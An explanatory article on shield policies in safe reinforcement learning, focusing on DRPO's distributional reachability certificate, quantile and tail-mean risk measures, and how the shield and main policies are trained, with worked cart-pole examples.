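# Shield policies in safe reinforcement learning: training a second policy to minimise a risk quantile

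## What a shield policy is and why a second policy is used

In safe reinforcement learning, a shield policy is a controller that learns only to keep a system within its safety limits. It works beside a main policy, which learns to do the task, and takes over for a step when the main policy's proposed action looks too risky. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which the shield policy minimises a high quantile of predicted future constraint violation, which is roughly a bad-case forecast rather than an average one. The whole algorithm is called Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO).

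In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it reads the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time. The discount factor γ is just below 1 (0.99 in DRPO), so each reward counts slightly less than the one before.

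Recovery methods of this kind usually use actor-critic training, in which two neural networks learn together. The critic estimates the Q-value, which is the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then continues with its policy. The actor is the policy itself, and training shifts it towards actions with higher Q-values. Training also reduces the gap between the critic's estimate for one step and the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next step. A safety critic works the same way but predicts future risk instead of return.

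One of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues tried DRPO is a small one that Luo and Ma (2021) designed, in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, to put reward and safety in conflict. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ, and the speeds at which the two are changing. The action is a push to the left or right. The cart starts in the middle with the pole upright, and the reward at each step of a 1,000-step episode is x², so a cart that stays at 0.9 gets 0.81 a step while a cart at 0.5 gets 0.25. But the cart must stay within 0.9 of the centre, and the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The reward is therefore highest right at the position limit, and a good policy moves the cart slowly towards that limit and stops just before it.

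A constraint function h turns the safety rule into a number that is above zero exactly when the system breaks the rule. For the cart, h can be the largest of x − 0.9, −0.9 − x, θ − 0.2 and −0.2 − θ. At x = 0.85 with the pole at 0.05 radians, the four values are −0.05, −1.75, −0.15 and −0.25, so h = −0.05 and the cart is just within the rule. At x = 0.95, h is 0.05 and the cart breaks the rule.

### Lawful now and already lost

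But h describes only the present moment. Suppose the cart at 0.85 is still rolling fast to the right. It has 0.05 of track left, and braking hard enough to stop in that space would tip the pole forward past its limit. The cart and pole are both still within their limits, but no sequence of pushes can keep them both there.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the everyday example of a car that has not hit the pedestrian ahead but cannot stop in time, even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable because, although it is not itself a violation, every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They add that the driver never needs to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop.

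Checking only that the next state is lawful therefore does not protect the system. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states. An untrusted controller moves the system from the first state to the second, which is lawful, so the check passes. The system then goes straight into the third state, which is unsafe. Adding more lawful states in between only postpones the violation. Checking that the next state belongs to a recoverable set does work, because a safe controller can keep the system inside that set.

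The same thing happens on a cart and pole. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) plots two trajectories of the same backup policy, both starting inside the permitted box of states. The policy steers the first back to a region where it can guarantee safety, but the second leaves the box.

So a backup policy has to act while h is still below zero, and how far below depends on the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state so that it allows for the system's inertia and gives the backup controller time to work. Recoverability also depends on which policy acts next. For example, a good braking policy could save a rolling cart that would be lost if the main policy kept pushing it.

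### One policy with a limit on its average cost

The usual way to add safety keeps a single policy and sets it a limit. Let the cost c be 1 at any step where h is above zero and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ η

E is the expected value, r is the reward, and η is the amount of cost the designer will tolerate. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

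A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty. Training maximises the return minus λ times the excess cost (expected cost minus η). During training, λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while the policy stays under it. If the cart keeps running off the track, λ rises until the penalty for crashing outweighs the reward near the edge.

This approach is general and fairly simple, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the limit applies only to the average cost. When an episode ends at the first violation, as it does in the cart task, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, ignoring discounting. A limit of 0.05 then permits five crashes in a hundred episodes. The average also doesn't show which starting positions lead to crashes, so a policy that always survives from 95% of them and always crashes from the other 5% meets the limit. *RECREG*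 (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the approach as often inappropriate in highly safety-critical domains for this reason.

Setting the limit η to zero does not guarantee safety in practice, because training relies on a learned estimate of the expected cost, and that estimate can be near zero even when violations are still possible. In theory, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) observe in *Recovery RL*, a zero limit without discounting gives a robust control problem, which tolerates no violations.

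The other weakness is that a policy that learns about danger from costs has to incur some of them during training. Luo and Ma found that several leading methods of this kind needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple inverted pendulum. That many are harmless in a simulator, but they are a lot for a physical robot that someone has to repair.

The multiplier λ also causes problems because it reacts late. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which λ is too low and the policy violates the constraint, then λ overshoots and the policy becomes overcautious. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats updating λ as a control problem and reports less oscillation, so far in simulated environments. Separate multipliers for separate states, which DRPO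 also uses, are even harder to train stably.

A second policy does not fully solve these problems. Recovery RL, one of the methods that Luo and Ma tested, already has two policies. Luo and Ma's own algorithm had no violations in any of their four tasks, but it starts from a policy known to be safe, and Yu and colleagues object that such a policy is hard to obtain for complex tasks. If a shield policy starts untrained, it is realistic to hope that it will reduce violations, but not that it will eliminate them.

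### One step with two policies

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue for a second policy because a single policy must explore to learn the task but hold back to stay safe, and optimising for both at once can make it worse at the task. Yu and colleagues give the more practical reason that a partly trained main policy may balance reward and safety badly because it has had too few updates, so a second policy should catch its mistakes in the meantime.

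Take the cart at x = 0.8, moving right. During training, one step of DRPO goes like this:

1. The main policy reads the state and proposes an action a, say a firm push to the right, where the reward is higher.
2. The shield policy reads the same state and supplies its own action, say a push that begins to slow the cart while keeping the pole up.
3. The safety critic scores the proposal a. The score is a pessimistic prediction of the worst constraint value to come if the cart takes action a now and follows the shield policy from then on.
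4. If the score is zero or below, the cart executes a. If the score is above zero, the cart executes the shield policy's action instead. This replacement is an override.

The cart moves, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the procedure starts again. An override lasts one step, so the main policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes.

The third step is the most important part of the design. The score assumes that the shield policy acts after the push, so it measures whether the cart could still recover. An override can therefore happen at x = 0.8, where h is −0.1 and the cart has broken no rule. This scoring also gives the main policy more freedom, because the critic can allow one firm push that is harmless when followed by careful braking, even where ten in a row might be fatal.

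A veto alone is not enough, because the cart has to do something at every step and an idle motor lets the pole fall. The system needs a policy that can choose suitable actions in exactly the situations where the main policy has gone wrong. Training for reward does little to prepare a policy for those situations.

The arrangement works only if the safety critic is accurate and the backup policy's actions lower the risk, conditions that Thananjeyan and colleagues state for their own version. Neither holds at the start of DRPO's training, when both the critic and the shield policy are untrained. If the critic misses a danger, the shield policy does not take over. A critic that rates every state as dangerous keeps the cart safe in the middle of the track, where it earns no reward. When a violation is already unavoidable, the shield policy can at best make it smaller.

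### From Simplex to DRPO

Switching between two controllers is a much older technique than the learned policies it is now used with. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture for factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to update their control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a demonstration in which a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the controller and add any bugs they liked, and their code could improve the control but not degrade it.

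Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides between them. They apply it to neural networks on a pendulum and a small rover. The Boeing 777 also uses a version of this architecture. According to Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the aircraft's sophisticated normal controller is meant to keep it within the range that a secondary controller can handle, and the secondary controller uses 747 control laws with over 25 years of service.

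In Simplex, the backup controller can be trusted because it is simple enough to verify or has been used long enough to be well understood. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". DRPO also switches to a backup, but its shield policy is a neural network that is no easier to verify than the main policy it overrides, so it lacks the main reason for trusting the backup in Simplex. The advantage is that nobody has to design a safe controller by hand, which may not be practical for a robot that navigates by lidar.

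The word "shield" came into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) computes a shield in advance from a logical safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield then blocks or corrects unsafe actions and leaves the rest alone. Recovery RL (2020) does not require a model. It learns both the safety critic and the backup policy from data, and measures risk as the expected discounted probability of a violation. DRPO (Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses a model again, but a learned one. It measures risk with a quantile because such a model can be wrong, and an average over its predictions may look safe even when some of the predicted futures end in a crash. The quantile has not become standard. RECREG (Goodall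 and Belardinelli) trains its backup policy to maximise the probability of staying safe, and provides safety and convergence proofs that Recovery RL lacked.

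## Choosing the risk measure: worst future violation and its quantile

DRPO's safety critic gives each proposed action one score, and the shield policy takes over when that score is above zero. The designer has to choose what the score measures, such as the expected sum of future costs, the probability that a violation ever happens, or the worst value that the constraint function h will reach.

These measures differ even when there is only one possible future. In one of the tasks that Yu and colleagues used, a small robot drives to a goal while staying out of marked hazards. Here h is the robot's depth inside the nearest hazard, and it is negative outside. Suppose that an episode continues after a violation, and compare four runs:

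| Run | Summed cost (steps in violation) | Any violation? | Worst h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the edge of a hazard for 20 steps | 20 | yes | 0.01 |
| Cuts deep into a hazard for 2 steps | 2 | yes | 0.30 |
| Passes just outside a hazard | 0 | no | −0.02 |
| Passes well clear | 0 | no | −0.50 |

The shallow run has ten times the summed cost of the deep one, but both have the same probability of violation. Only the worst value of h distinguishes the near miss from the run that stays well clear of violation. This matters during training because h carries information at every safe step, whereas costs stay at zero until the first violation.

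The worst value has drawbacks too. It ignores how long a violation lasts, and it depends on how the designer scales h. In the cart task, the cart being 0.05 metres from its position limit counts the same as the pole being 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from its angle limit, though there is no physical reason to consider them equally dangerous.

Yu and colleagues call the worst-value score a reachability certificate, after reachability analysis, the part of control theory that works out which states can lead into a forbidden region. The policy's feasible set consists of the states in which at least one action scores zero or below. From these states, the policy should be able to avoid violations indefinitely. They prefer this certificate to the alternatives because it is meant to find as many such states as possible, which gives the main policy more freedom to earn reward.

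### The reachability equation

Suppose for now that each action has one definite outcome. The worst value from now on is either the present h or the worst value from the next step on, whichever is greater:

Q(s,a) = max{h(s,a), Q(next)}

Q(next) is the score of the next state and the action that the policy takes there. The equation is true, but it is a poor basis for learning because it also has false solutions. Suppose h never exceeds 1 and an untrained critic gives every state a score of 5. The larger of h and 5 is always 5, so the scores already satisfy the equation and training has nothing to correct. Calculations with the undiscounted equation therefore have to start from a specific initial guess, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and a randomly initialised neural network does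 not supply one.

Discounting removes the false solutions. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, take the idea from 2019 work by Fisac and colleagues and interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends now, and the only value that counts is the present h. With probability γ it continues, and the greater of h and the next score counts. Weighting the two cases gives the equation on which DRPO trains:

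Q(s,a) = (1 − γ)·h(s,a) + γ·max{h(s,a), Q(next)}

The first term ties the score to the present margin of safety. The second passes information about future danger back, one step per update, to the actions that lead to it. If the critic now starts with 5 everywhere and h is −1, the first update gives 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 5 = 4.94, and the scores keep falling towards their correct values. Each full update shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Such an update is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. With γ = 0.99, halving an error takes about 69 updates.

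The equation is still in use. Rao and colleagues build on it with the signs reversed, so that positive values are safe.

### A violation that scores as safe

Discounting has a side effect at the zero threshold. Suppose that h is −1 now and 0.005 at the next step, which is also the worst step. The next score is then 0.005, and the present one is:

Q = 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.005 = −0.01 + 0.00495 = −0.00505

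The score is below zero, so DRPO would execute the action and the system would violate its constraint one step later. The score is negative because it includes an imaginary 1% chance that the episode ends before the violation. In that case the worst value is −1, which is very safe, and 1% of −1 outweighs 99% of 0.005.

The score can underestimate the true worst value but never overestimate it, because it is an average of numbers that are no higher than that value. So if the critic is exact, a positive score means that a violation is coming, but a score of zero or below does not mean that the system is safe. A safety check should preferably overestimate the risk.

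The error also grows with the number of steps before the peak. If h stays at −m for n steps and then peaks at v, the equation gives −(1 − γⁿ)·m + γⁿ·v. For a cart in the middle of the track with the pole upright, h is −0.2 because the pole is 0.2 radians from its limit. If h stayed at −0.2 for 50 steps and then peaked, any violation smaller than about 0.13 would score as safe. A real cart approaches its limit gradually, which makes the error smaller. But violations in DRPO's training data are usually small, because each episode ends at the first violation, when h has had only one step to rise above zero.

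Later checks detect the danger, since h rises towards zero as the cart nears the limit, but this may be too late. The score assumes that the shield policy takes over after the proposed action, so once it turns positive, even the shield policy can't prevent the violation if that action is taken. The shield has to find a better action at that step, and there may not be one.

One remedy is to add a margin ε and override whenever the score is above −ε instead of above zero. In the two-step example, ε = 0.01 is enough. In the 50-step cart example, catching every violation takes a margin of about 0.08. The cart could then rest no further out than x = 0.82, where it earns 0.67 per step instead of almost 0.81.

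Moving γ nearer to 1 also helps. With γ = 0.999, the score in the two-step example is −0.001 + 0.004995 = 0.003995, which correctly triggers an override, and the cart's margin shrinks to about 0.01. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation converges to the original one as γ approaches 1. However, learning is slower, because halving an error now takes about 690 updates. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the discount by using a limited time horizon, so that exact values can spread backwards from the final step.

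### Why DRPO's definition does not match its equation

Yu and colleagues define the certificate as the worst discounted constraint value, the maximum of γᵗ·h over all future steps t. They then present the equation above as the way to compute it, but the equation gives a different quantity.

If a run stays safe for ever at h = −0.1, its discounted values are −0.1, −0.099, −0.098 and so on, rising towards zero because discounting a negative number makes it larger. The definition therefore gives this run, and every other endless safe run, a score of 0, which is the limit that the values approach. The training equation instead gives 0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.1, which preserves the margin.

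Akametalu and colleagues noticed this problem with plain discounting in 2018. They shift the constraint function by a constant L so that it never changes sign, discount the shifted values, and then undo the shift. This keeps the margins of safe runs but makes the zero threshold inexact again. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) instead keep the plain discounted value and derive an equation that matches it. They work in continuous time, but for a single discrete step and with DRPO's sign convention, the equation becomes Q = max{h, γ·Q(next)}. The score is then above zero exactly when there is a violation, because multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign.

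The table compares these rules on the two examples, with γ = 0.99 except where it gives another value.

| Rule | h = −1, then a peak of 0.005 | h = −0.1 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value without discounting | 0.005 | −0.1 |
| DRPO's training equation | −0.00505 | −0.1 |
| DRPO's training equation, γ = 0.999 | 0.003995 | −0.1 |
| Plain discounted worst value (DRPO's definition, El-Hajj and colleagues) | 0.00495 | 0 |
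| Shifted and discounted, L = 1 (Akametalu and colleagues) | −0.00505 | −0.1 |

An exact sign would work badly for the shield in DRPO because, if every safe run scores 0, any allowance for uncertainty pushes the score above zero and the shield policy overrides everything. DRPO needs safe actions to score clearly below zero, and its training equation achieves this. Anyone reimplementing the method should therefore follow the equation rather than the definition.

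### From one future to many

So far, "worst" has meant the worst moment within a single future. When an action can lead to several futures, the equation must also combine them. Rao and colleagues take the expected value over next states, but an average can hide crashes here just as an average cost can. Suppose that h peaks at −0.3 in 95 of 100 possible futures and at 0.1 in the other five. The average is −0.28, so the action passes despite a 5% chance of a crash.

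The futures can differ for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty. If gusts of wind hit the cart at random, its next state varies even for someone who knows the physics perfectly. The second is uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent collects data. For example, the friction of the track may be constant but unknown. DRPO deals mainly with epistemic uncertainty because it trains its policies largely on imagined data.

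DRPO simulates futures with an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The networks start from different random weights and train on different batches of the same experience, so their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. The algorithm starts from a state that the real system has visited, picks a network at random, and draws the next state from its prediction. It repeats this for ten steps, picking a network again each time. Many such runs from similar situations give a spread of certificate values, and the distributional reachability certificate (DRC) is a learned probability distribution over them.

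The variance of the DRC mixes uncertainty about the model with randomness in the environment, because each network adds its own random noise to the disagreement between networks. Yu and colleagues describe it as representing uncertainty about the model. The distinction hardly matters for a single decision, since wind and unknown friction can both tip the pole over. But the mixture makes the score harder to interpret, because a large variance could mean that the agent needs more data, or that the track is windy and more data will not help.

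Picking a new network at every step may also make the spread too narrow. If the real track is more slippery than expected, it is more slippery at every step, so the errors build up in one direction. Ten equal errors then add up to ten times one error, while ten independent errors would partly cancel and typically add up to only about three times one error.

### Training the distribution

DRPO's critic represents the DRC as a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. For each state and action, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. One training update works like this:

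1. The algorithm takes an imagined transition, consisting of a state, an action, the value of h and a next state.
2. The shield policy chooses an action in the next state, and a slowly updated copy of the critic draws a random value from its own distribution for that state and action.
3. The algorithm puts this value into the reachability equation as Q(next), which gives a target y.
4. It adjusts μ and σ to make y more probable under the critic's Gaussian.

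Formally, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the distribution of targets and the critic's. For a Gaussian, this means minimising the average of

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The squared term is large when a target lies many standard deviations from the mean, which pushes σ up. The log σ term pushes σ back down, so the critic cannot lower its loss just by predicting a very wide distribution. The best fit has the same mean and standard deviation as the targets. This loss fits the whole distribution and gives no extra weight to the dangerous tail, although the override decision depends on that tail.

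### Reading off a quantile

The β-quantile is the value that a random quantity stays at or below with probability at least β. In finance it goes by the name value-at-risk. If the β-quantile of the worst future h is zero or below, then at least a share β of the predicted futures contain no violation. For a Gaussian, the quantile is simple to compute:

Z_β = μ + Φ⁻¹(β)·σ

Φ⁻¹(β) converts the chosen probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that the critic gives an action μ = −0.20 and σ = 0.08:

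| β | Standard deviations | Quantile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.841 | 1 | −0.20 + 0.08 = −0.12 | execute the action |
| 0.977 | 2 | −0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 | execute the action |
| 0.999 | 3 | −0.20 + 0.24 = +0.04 | override |

The same action with the same prediction passes at two standard deviations and fails at three. The result changes at 2.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.994. The shield policy is also trained to minimise this quantile.

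The quantile also becomes less conservative as the model improves. If more data halve σ to 0.04, the three-standard-deviation quantile drops to −0.08 and the action passes. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that the method does not stay overcautious. They used two standard deviations for the cart and a simulated quadrotor, but only one standard deviation for two robot navigation tasks. One standard deviation nominally tolerates a violation in about 16% of futures, which is a high rate for a policy meant to prevent violations.

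### When the bell curve does not fit

For the earlier action with 95 futures at −0.3 and five at 0.1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.087. Its three-standard-deviation quantile is about −0.02, so the action passes a test that nominally allows one violation in a thousand, even though one in twenty of its futures contains a violation. The Gaussian can also overestimate risk. If 95 futures peak at −0.05 and five at −0.5, the two-standard-deviation quantile is 0.12 and the shield policy takes over, even though none of the futures contains a violation.

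Distributions like these are plausible, because an attempt to brake often either works or fails. The usual argument for a Gaussian, that the sum of many small independent effects tends towards one, does not apply here because the reachability certificate tracks a maximum rather than a sum. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian may be a coarse approximation and refer readers to more advanced methods.

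The main alternative is quantile regression, which estimates quantiles directly without assuming a shape for the distribution. To learn a 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit of error when a target lies above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it lies below. The upward and downward pulls on the estimate balance when 5% of the targets lie above it, because 5% × 0.95 equals 95% × 0.05. A network can learn many quantiles at once this way and so approximate the whole distribution.

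Quantile regression is not a complete solution, because extreme quantiles depend on rare samples. At β = 0.999, only one target in a thousand lies above the correct value. A fixed set of quantiles may not include a level that high. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, for example, the highest is at about 98.4%. Quantile regression can also learn the shape of a tail only if the ensemble's imagined futures contain it.

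### Counting how bad the tail is

A quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The tail mean, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average of those outcomes. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, show that the tail mean and the ordinary average are both weighted averages of the quantiles. The ordinary average weights all the quantiles equally, while the tail mean uses only the worst ones.

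Suppose h peaks at −0.2 in 96% of futures for each of two actions. In the remaining 4%, the first action leads to a violation of 0.01 and the second to a violation of 0.5. The 95% quantile is −0.2 for both, so both pass. The tail mean over the worst 5% is −0.03 for the first action and 0.36 for the second, so only the first passes.

The tail mean is never lower than the quantile at the same β, so requiring the tail mean to be zero or below is the stricter test. It is the better choice when a deep violation does far more harm than a shallow one. A quantile is better when all violations are equally unacceptable, or when the scale of h is arbitrary. Doubling every positive value of h while leaving the negative ones alone can turn a tail mean from negative to positive, but it cannot change the sign of a true quantile, which depends only on how many futures contain a violation.

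With a Gaussian critic, choosing between the quantile and the tail mean makes little difference, because both equal the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. At β = 0.977, that number is about 2 for the quantile and 2.37 for the tail mean. Under the tail mean, the action with μ = −0.20 and σ = 0.08 scores −0.01 and still barely passes. The tail mean offers a large benefit only if the critic learns the real shape of the tail.

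### Evidence from Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, compared two versions of their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic: one whose critic learns a Gaussian and one whose critic uses quantile regression. The algorithm has a single policy and limits the tail mean of that policy's total cost.

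Yang and colleagues first compared a Gaussian critic with a quantile-regression critic in a toy game where a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. More risk brings more information (the reward) but leaves more traces (the cost). When every spy completed 100 missions, the total cost roughly followed a bell curve, and both critics kept the average of the worst 10% of outcomes within the limit. In a second version, spies who had found too little after five missions had to retire early, which gave the distribution of total cost two peaks. The quantile-regression critic still met the limit, but the Gaussian critic did not. The Gaussian critic was safe only when the limit applied to the average of at least the worst 70% of outcomes, and it became less safe as the limit was applied to a smaller share of the worst outcomes, which should have made it more cautious.

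The same problem appeared in simulated robot navigation, where both versions had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes below 25:

| Task and critic | Average cost, worst half | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, Gaussian | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| Reaching goals, quantile regression | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| Pressing buttons, Gaussian | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Pressing buttons, quantile regression | 20.1 | 0.6 |

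The weight on safety soon fell to a low value and the policies stopped becoming safer, which suggests that the Gaussian critic rated unsafe policies as safe. The quantile-regression version was safer, but its return was less than half as high in the first task and almost zero in the second, where an algorithm with no safety limit achieved 21.4.

These results are a warning for DRPO but do not test it directly. Yang and colleagues model the total cost, not the worst value of h, and they deal with randomness in the world and the policy, not errors in a learned model. They also say their method cannot ensure safety during training, which is DRPO's main purpose.

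### Quantile methods from 2025

In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) constrain the quantile directly. Keeping the cost within a limit in at least 95% of episodes is the same as keeping the 95% quantile of the cost within that limit. Their algorithm estimates this quantile from batches of real episodes and shifts the policy towards behaviour whose cost stays below it. The exact gradient also involves dividing by the probability density at the quantile, which is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues leave the density out. Because it is positive, this changes the size of each step but not its direction.

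The "tilted" update corrects the overshooting of the multiplier λ. Suppose the limit is 15 and the quantile starts at 60. Each update then raises λ in proportion to the excess of 45. Once the policy is safe, λ falls in proportion to at most 15, because the quantile cannot go below zero. As a result, λ rises quickly at first and falls slowly later. When the quantile is usually above the limit, the tilted update makes upward steps smaller and downward steps larger.

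Li and colleagues tested the tilted method on three robot navigation tasks. A standard method that limits the average cost kept the average near the limit of 15, but fewer than 70% of its episodes stayed within it. In the simplest task, where the target was to keep 95% of episodes within the limit, the tilted method reached 95% with a return of 14.2. An earlier quantile-constrained method from 2022 reached 97%, but its return was only 2.1. In the two harder tasks, the tilted method fell slightly short of the target, at 94% and 93%. The tilt accounts for much of the gain, since removing it cut the return from 14.2 to 10.3 in the simplest task and from 12.5 to 5.3 in the next one.

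This is good evidence that a quantile constraint controls something that an average does not. It is weaker evidence for DRPO's version, because Li and colleagues measure the quantile on real episodes, so the agent has to go through the unsafe ones.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence about safety. Its method uses quantile regression to learn the task cost and adds a penalty when the tail mean of a separate violation cost is too high. This clearly improved task performance: over 100 test episodes, the simulated robot reached 448 goals, against 329 with a penalty on the average violation cost and 239 with no penalty. But the average violation costs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so any effect on safety is hard to see.

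Enwerem and colleagues also avoid a Gaussian for the violation cost by using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each observed cost and adds the bumps up. The tail probabilities differed from those of a normal distribution by about 0.04 at β = 0.90 and 0.95, and by 0.027 at β = 0.99. The gap at β = 0.99 is larger than the 1% of outcomes that should lie beyond a 99% quantile.

### What the β guarantee assumes

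Yu and colleagues state that if the β-quantile is zero or below, the system stays safe with probability at least β. This depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the learned distribution covers the true value. The five networks all learn from the same experience, so they can make similar wrong predictions, for example about a part of the track that the cart has never visited. The quantile is then misleadingly low where the agent has the least experience. Conformal correction, which adjusts predictions using their past errors, is one way to check the coverage.

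The Gaussian also has to be accurate in the tail, and a score of zero or below has to mean that no violation follows. The discount breaks the second condition even when the critic has no uncertainty. In the two-step example, if the critic's score of −0.00505 had zero variance, every quantile would equal that score and the action would pass at any β, but the violation would still be certain.

Finally, the probability is calculated as if the shield policy acts at every later step, but the main policy makes a new proposal at the next one. A β of 0.977 therefore applies to each check separately, and the risks can add up over an episode of the cart task, which can contain 1,000 checks. Moghimi and Ku describe a related problem with applying a fixed risk measure at every step: guarding against the worst 10% of outcomes from some later state is not the same as guarding against the worst 10% from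 the start.

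## Training the shield policy and the main policy

DRPO trains its safety critic and shield policy while the main policy learns the task, using a small amount of real experience and a much larger amount of simulated experience. The shield policy learns to minimise the β-quantile of the DRC, and the main policy receives a penalty when that quantile is too high.

### One round of training

Before any learning, a random policy acts for a while to fill a buffer, which is a store of past transitions. Yu and colleagues collect 1,000 steps this way for the cart, 1,800 for the quadrotor and 5,000 for the navigation robots. No shield exists yet, so the violations in this phase count against the method. After that, each real time step brings one round of training:

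1. The main policy proposes an action, the quantile decides whether the shield policy's action replaces it, and the algorithm stores the resulting transition.
2. Four times per episode, the five dynamics models train on all the real data collected so far. Each adjusts its predicted mean and variance to make the recorded next states and rewards more probable.
3. The algorithm picks 100 real states and simulates ten steps from each, which gives up to 1,000 imagined transitions. The main policy chooses the actions.
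4. The reward critic and the DRC each receive ten updates. Every update uses 256 transitions, of which about nine in ten are imagined.
5. The two actors, which are the main policy and the shield policy, each receive five updates.
6. The multiplier λ receives two updates.

Training on the cart task lasts 50 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or about 50,000 real steps in total. The imagined data make it possible to train the critics ten times per real step. Yu and colleagues keep the simulations short because model errors build up with every step. The DRC can still learn about dangers more than ten steps away, because the reachability equation passes information back from state to state.

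The imagined runs have no overrides, so the DRC can learn about dangerous actions without damaging a robot. But these runs show little of what happens when the shield policy acts for many steps in a row. The DRC has to estimate this from single steps, using the action the shield policy would take in each next state. Its score is an extrapolation where the data contain few similar actions.

### The two actor losses

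Training lowers one loss for each policy:

Shield policy: E[Z_β(s,a)], where the shield policy chooses a

Main policy: E[−Q(s,a) + λ(s)·Z_β(s,a)], where the main policy chooses a

Q is the reward critic's estimate of the return, and Z_β is the β-quantile of the DRC. Both losses are averages over states from the buffers. The shield policy's loss contains no reward. The main policy's loss also includes a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the policy exploring. This bonus comes from soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that DRPO uses to train its policies.

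Suppose the cart can push on, with Q = 60 and a quantile of 0.04, or brake, with Q = 58 and a quantile of −0.10. With λ = 10, pushing on has a loss of −59.6 and braking has a loss of −59, so training favours pushing on. With λ = 20, the losses are −59.2 and −60, so training favours braking. The preference switches to braking when λ rises above about 14.

Training adjusts the multiplier λ(s) to raise the main policy's loss, so λ(s) grows in states where the quantile of the main policy's action is positive and shrinks where the quantile is negative. In comfortably safe states, λ(s) falls towards zero and only the return matters.

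### Defining a β-shield policy

Yu and colleagues define the set of β-shield policies as follows:

Π_β = {π : Σₐ π(a|s)·Z_β(s,a;π) = minₐ Z_β(s,a;π)}

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and Z_β(s,a;π) is the quantile if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The left side is the average quantile of the actions the policy chooses, and the right side is the lowest quantile of any action. They are equal only if the policy puts all its probability on actions with the lowest quantile.

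The definition is circular because the shield policy chooses an action based on a quantile that depends on how the same policy acts afterwards. DRPO therefore alternates between re-fitting the DRC to the current shield policy and shifting the shield policy towards actions that the DRC scores lower.

DRPO's reachability certificate comes from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which tests its method on a point that moves along a line. The point must stay within 5 units of the centre, and it can accelerate or brake by at most 0.5. From speed v, it stops in a distance of v² under full braking and 2v² at half strength.

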